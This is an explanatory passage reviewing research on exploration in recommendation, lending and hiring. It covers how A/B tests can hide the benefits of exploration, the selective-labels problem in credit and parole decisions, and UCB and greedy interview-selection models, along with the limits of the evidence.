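Guiomar and colleagues also tested Centaur, a family of language models that other researchers had fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. The Centaur models did little better than guessing, and no better than comparable models without that training.

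## Evidence from recommendation, lending and hiring

In a laboratory task, a player who chooses badly loses a few points. When a video site, a bank or an employer tries something uncertain, viewers may waste their time, a borrower may default, or an interview may not lead to a hire. Companies therefore want evidence that exploration is worthwhile before they adopt it, but the tests they normally use tend to miss its benefits.

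### Why an ordinary test hides the benefit

Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, studied a short-video platform with billions of users. Its recommender narrows a catalogue of billions of videos to hundreds of candidates and ranks them by the viewer's likely response. It trains on how viewers respond to the videos it shows. It rarely shows new or little-watched videos, so it collects little data on them and keeps ranking them low.

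Platforms usually compare two systems with an *A/B test*, which randomly assigns users to two groups and gives each group a different system. Su and colleagues report that exploration often appears neutral or even harmful in such tests. Suppose exploration reduces enjoyable viewing by one minute a day for each user in the exploring group, but uncovers good videos that later give every user two extra minutes a day. Both groups draw on the same catalogue, so the exploring group gains a net one minute and the other group gains two. Exploration therefore looks one minute worse in the test, although switching everyone to it would gain each user a minute.

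Most tests are also too small to change the catalogue. If 5% of users explore all the videos, each video gets about a twentieth as many exploring viewers as it would in a full launch.

Su and colleagues therefore split the videos as well as the users. For example, one random 5% of users sees only one random 5% of the videos, and another 5% of users sees only a different 5%. One group's discoveries then can't reach the other, and each video gets as many exploring viewers as it would if everyone explored. They often keep all of a creator's videos in the same group, so that a creator's success in one group doesn't help the other.

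In the exploring group, the platform reserved some slots for videos that were new or had few positive interactions, and chose ones similar to what the viewer had watched. The other group kept the existing system, which had no explicit exploration. A video no longer qualified for the reserved slots once it passed a set number of positive interactions, and Su and colleagues counted only the interactions it received after that.

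| Positive interactions earned after exploration | Period | Change in the number of videos that reached this level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The last three rows are the strongest evidence, because a video that earns a million interactions has kept getting viewers through the ordinary ranking long after its reserved slots ended. The increase is about the same at every level from 10,000 upwards, which suggests that the additional successful videos were about as good as the existing ones. However, Su and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, and few videos in any group can have reached 10 million interactions.

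### From more videos to satisfied users

Having more videos succeed is worthwhile only if viewers benefit. Su and colleagues tested this by hiding videos from some users. For four weeks, two groups, each with 5% of the traffic, used the same recommender, but the platform hid a random share of the catalogue from one group. The hidden set was fixed for each user but differed between users, so no video disappeared from the platform. The system nominated extra candidates to replace the hidden videos and keep the number of videos ranked the same.

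Su and colleagues then counted satisfied daily users, meaning people who used the platform that day and were predicted by a model to rate their interactions as satisfactory in a survey. The number fell significantly for every share of the catalogue they removed, and the drop grew over the four weeks. The drop was roughly proportional to the loss of videos that could find an audience.

The argument for exploration combines the two experiments. Exploration increases the number of videos that find an audience, and reducing that number lowers the number of satisfied users. If the second relationship also holds for increases, exploration makes more users satisfied. Su and colleagues call this last step a hypothesis and warn that the effect may level off once the catalogue is large enough. A random cut also removes established favourites, whereas exploration adds videos that users aren't attached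 to yet, so adding videos may not gain as many satisfied users as removing the same number loses.

An experiment by Su and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They trained one model on records from users of an exploring system and another on records from users of the existing system. Both models then made recommendations purely by exploitation. The model trained on the exploring system's records produced higher long-term user satisfaction, and its lead grew over three months. Because the models differed only in their training data, the gain must have come from better records.

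Finally, Su and colleagues used a form of Thompson sampling to rank videos. In an ordinary six-week A/B test with 0.3% of the traffic in each group, the number of satisfied daily users rose steadily, so ordinary tests can show a benefit from exploration. When they split the videos as well as the traffic, the number of videos that reached 100 interactions within a week rose by 5.3%, a much smaller gain than with reserved slots.

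### When the greedy system wins the test

Shared data can also make an A/B test pick the wrong system. Both systems usually train on the same pool of results, so a greedy system can learn from the other system's exploration while the other system bears the losses. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, worked out when this reverses the test's result.

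In their model, each algorithm gets one user per round, and both algorithms choose using all results so far. Suppose 20,000 people visit a site with two arms, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. The table shows approximate regret for UCB1 and for a greedy learner that starts by trying each arm once.

| | Serving all 20,000 visitors alone | Serving 10,000 visitors each and sharing data |
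|---|---|---|
| Greedy learner | at least 580 | 3 |
| UCB1 | 110 | 110 |

In the test, UCB1 keeps returning to the neglected arm, and its results soon correct any wrong estimate that the greedy learner acts on. The greedy learner then plays the better arm while UCB1 continues to check the worse one, so the greedy learner appears to win by about 107. If the site then switches every visitor to the greedy learner, it loses the exploration that the greedy learner relied on and does worse than it would with UCB1 by at least 470.

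Li and colleagues prove that the greedy learner's regret stays below a fixed limit when it shares data with UCB or with an algorithm that explores at random often enough. Its regret grows linearly when it learns only from its own data. The test therefore gets the direction of the difference wrong and greatly understates its size.

The test picks the better algorithm when both explore enough. Li and colleagues compared pairs of UCB algorithms and pairs of algorithms that explore at random. In each pair, one algorithm explored more than the other, and neither explored too little. The one that explored more had higher regret both alone and in the test, because the other algorithm's data did not stop it from making unnecessary tries. In simulations of Thompson sampling with wrong starting beliefs, the better algorithm also did better in the test on average. But they conjecture that no test design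 ranks every pair of algorithms correctly.

They also describe a field experiment on a large recommender in which one group of users was shown more content that had been published recently. Users in the other group also began to consume more of this content, although their algorithm had not changed. The experimenters had assigned whole countries to one group or the other, so the influence of friends is an unlikely explanation.

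A company can prevent this leak by separating the data, as Su and colleagues did, but then each model has less data to learn from and the company must maintain two sets of models. It can also run the two systems at different times, but demand also changes over time. Li and colleagues' model assumes that all users have the same tastes. On a highly personalised site, one user's results may have little effect on what another sees, and the bias would be smaller.

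Effects can also leak between test groups through people who deal with both. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes a late-2025 test in which a job-matching site tried recommendations designed to keep users from leaving. The site assigned recruiters to groups at random but measured whether job seekers left, so one job seeker could encounter recruiters from both groups.

### Outcomes that only accepted applicants reveal

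A bank only finds out whether people repay if it lends to them. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, and it also affects bail, parole and hiring decisions.

Suppose a bank earns $300 on each repaid loan and loses $700 on each default, so it breaks even if 70% of borrowers repay. Every year, 800 people with long credit histories and 200 with short ones apply. Early on, the bank lent to ten people with short histories and only six repaid, a piece of bad luck with about a one in eight chance of happening. The bank therefore estimates that 60% of the group will repay and rejects all its later applicants.

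| | Long credit history | Short credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Share who would repay | 85% | 80% |
| Bank's record after one more year | about 680 of 800 | 6 of 10 |
| Bank's record after ten more years | about 6,800 of 8,000 | 6 of 10 |

An auditor who checked the bank's predictions against its new loans would find the predictions accurate. However, the bank gives up an average profit of $100 on each applicant it wrongly rejects, or $20,000 a year. Each year, 160 people who would have repaid get no loan.

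The bank could instead lend to one in ten of these applicants. After five years it would have 100 more results, and the group's record would have about a 99% chance of being above 70%. If the group actually repaid only 60% of the time, the experiment would cost about $2,000 a year. The same problem occurs in real lending. The lender audited in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) approves and prices loans with no human involved, and the audit's repayment records cover only the loans the lender funded.

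In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) simulated a new bank using data on American credit scores, which ran from 300 to about 820. The bank needed 70% of its loans repaid. It first lent only to people above a cautious cut-off score, fitted a curve to their repayments, and then lent to everyone whose predicted chance of repaying was above 70%. When the initial cut-off was 650 or higher, the resulting rule was essentially useless, no matter how much data the bank collected. With a more lenient cut-off, the bank could come close to the best possible rule.

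Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that repeated updating may not help. A bank never reaches the best rule if its first rule is stricter than the best one and no update accepts a type of applicant that the previous rule rejected. Many learning methods keep rejecting those applicants when they make no errors on their data. A bank so strict that every borrower repays gets no sign that it should change, although it may be rejecting many good customers.

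Their remedy is to give every type of applicant some chance of acceptance and to weight each result by one divided by that chance. In one version, the bank accepts everyone its formula favours and accepts others with a probability that shrinks as their score falls. The probability is at least 50% at a score of 0, 12% at −2 and 2% at −4. The bank could also select applicants without randomness, for example by accepting every twentieth applicant it would otherwise reject.

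Kilbertus and colleagues compared exploring policies with a fixed cut-off on records of offenders in Broward County, Florida, with release on parole as the decision and rearrest within two years as the outcome. The cut-off did slightly better at first, but the exploring policies soon overtook it and had made up for their early losses by about the hundredth of 200 updates. They also released white and non-white offenders at more similar rates than the cut-off did, although this version of the experiment did not require them to.

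The simulation used old records, and nobody was released because of it. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that the records probably have the same selection problem, since they cover only some offenders. They also accept that making decisions by chance raises ethical questions in criminal justice that do not arise when a bank risks its own money.

*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) studies the case in which all applicants look alike to the decision maker. If later payoffs count as much as early ones, the best policies always keep some chance of accepting people. The best policies are very different if later payoffs count for less, as they were for the sellers who discount future income.

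### Choosing whom to interview

An employer finds out whether a candidate is worth hiring only after an interview. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) studied 88,666 applications to a large American company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about one in ten interviews led to a hire.

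They trained two algorithms on the candidates whom recruiters had interviewed in 2016 and 2017, and let both choose among the 39,947 applicants who came later:

- The *greedy model* picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed.
- The *UCB model* adds a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is larger for applicants whose education, work history or other features are unusual in the data.

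After every 100 applicants, each model updated its predictions with the results of its own choices. The models chose as many people as the recruiters had.

| Who chose | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Share of women | Estimated share hired after an interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Greedy model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| UCB model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Both models would have found many more suitable candidates than the recruiters did. To fill 100 jobs, the company would need to interview about 1,000 candidates chosen by recruiters, 310 chosen by the greedy model or 370 chosen by the UCB model. If these estimates are right, exploration adds about 60 interviews per 100 hires, which is small compared with the roughly 630 to 690 interviews that the models would avoid.

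The greedy and UCB models differ mainly in whom they choose to interview. Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. Their share of the greedy model's interviews was about a third of that, and their share of the UCB model's was nearly twice that, at 24%. Neither model had a diversity target. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the UCB model's data, the share fell to 14% and the estimated hiring rate fell slightly. They also tested a greedy model with a quota that matched the applicant pool. Only about 10% of its choices would have been hired, partly because the quota forced it to choose about one Black or Hispanic applicant from every 100, regardless of how strong that month's candidates were.

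### Estimating results for people nobody interviewed

The hiring rates in the table are estimates because recruiters never interviewed most of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues dealt with this in three ways.

The first comparison covered only candidates whom recruiters had interviewed. Applicants with high scores from either model were much more likely to be hired. A score that measured how much an applicant resembled the recruiters' usual choices was almost unrelated to hiring. Where the greedy model and the recruiters' score gave conflicting ratings, the company hired 17% to 20% of the candidates rated highly by the greedy model and 5% to 8% of those rated highly by the recruiters' score.

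They then used interviewed candidates to stand in for similar people who were not interviewed, applying the same kind of weighting as Kilbertus and colleagues. This produced the hiring rates in the table. The method works only if recruiters did not act on anything missing from the data, which is the problem of hidden causes again. That assumption is plausible here, because recruiters never met applicants and saw little beyond what the applicants had entered in a standard form.

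Finally, Li and colleagues used the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were more lenient than others. The applicants whom strict recruiters passed did no better in interviews than those whom lenient recruiters passed, which suggests that strict recruiters were not better at spotting good candidates. Among candidates who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter, those with high scores from either model were more likely to be hired.

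The study is stronger evidence that exploration changes who gets an interview than that it improves later decisions. Over the 16 months, the two models' estimated hiring rates never differed significantly, and the greedy model's average was slightly better. The UCB model showed a learning advantage only when Li and colleagues altered the data. In one simulation, they raised the quality of Black applicants during 2018 until every one would be hired if interviewed. The UCB model soon selected Black applicants almost exclusively, while the greedy model took much longer to detect the change.

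The test with real applicants may understate how much the models can learn, because they could add a result only when a recruiter had interviewed the same person. If the UCB model chose 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it learned only from those five. A live trial that randomly assigned applicants to recruiters or to one of the models would avoid this problem. *Sequential Hiring of Contingent Workers Through Learning-Based Optimization* (2026) also compares an optimistic algorithm with interview screening and trial periods at work. The algorithm did best, but this too was a simulation.

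### What companies measure and publish

The strongest field evidence comes from companies studying their own products. Everyone who wrote the video study worked at Google, and outsiders cannot rerun its experiments. The study reports percentage changes without the underlying counts, and it shows the size of the drop in satisfied users only in a graph. The hiring study has outside researchers but covers only one unnamed company.

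These studies also measure substitutes for the outcomes people care about. The video study relies on predicted survey answers. The hiring study counts a candidate as good if the company made an offer and the candidate accepted, so any bias in the interviewers' judgment carries over into the measure. Li, Raymond and Bergman would have liked to use job performance ratings, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in their training data had them. The parole data record rearrest, which depends on policing as well as on what people did after release.

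A substitute measure such as clicks can predict either more or fewer return visits, depending on how it is calculated. Return visits are rare, delayed and hard to attribute to any one recommendation, so *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) examines which kinds of activity predict them. Suppose a user normally sees 100 posts a day and clicks on 10, and one day she sees 200 and clicks on 15. Her clicks are high compared with her other days but low for the number of posts she saw. In that study, clicks and several other light forms of activity predicted more return visits when compared with the user's other days, and fewer when adjusted for the number of posts seen. A platform that explores to increase clicks could therefore conclude that it is succeeding or failing, depending on which calculation it uses.

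Few failures of exploration are published. A company that loses money on exploration has little reason to write about it, and a researcher who needs the company's permission to publish may not get it. Su and colleagues remark that ordinary tests often find no benefit, which implies that many such results exist. In some of those tests, sharing videos or data between the test groups probably hid a real gain. In others, exploration may have lost more than it gained. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without the details of the test.
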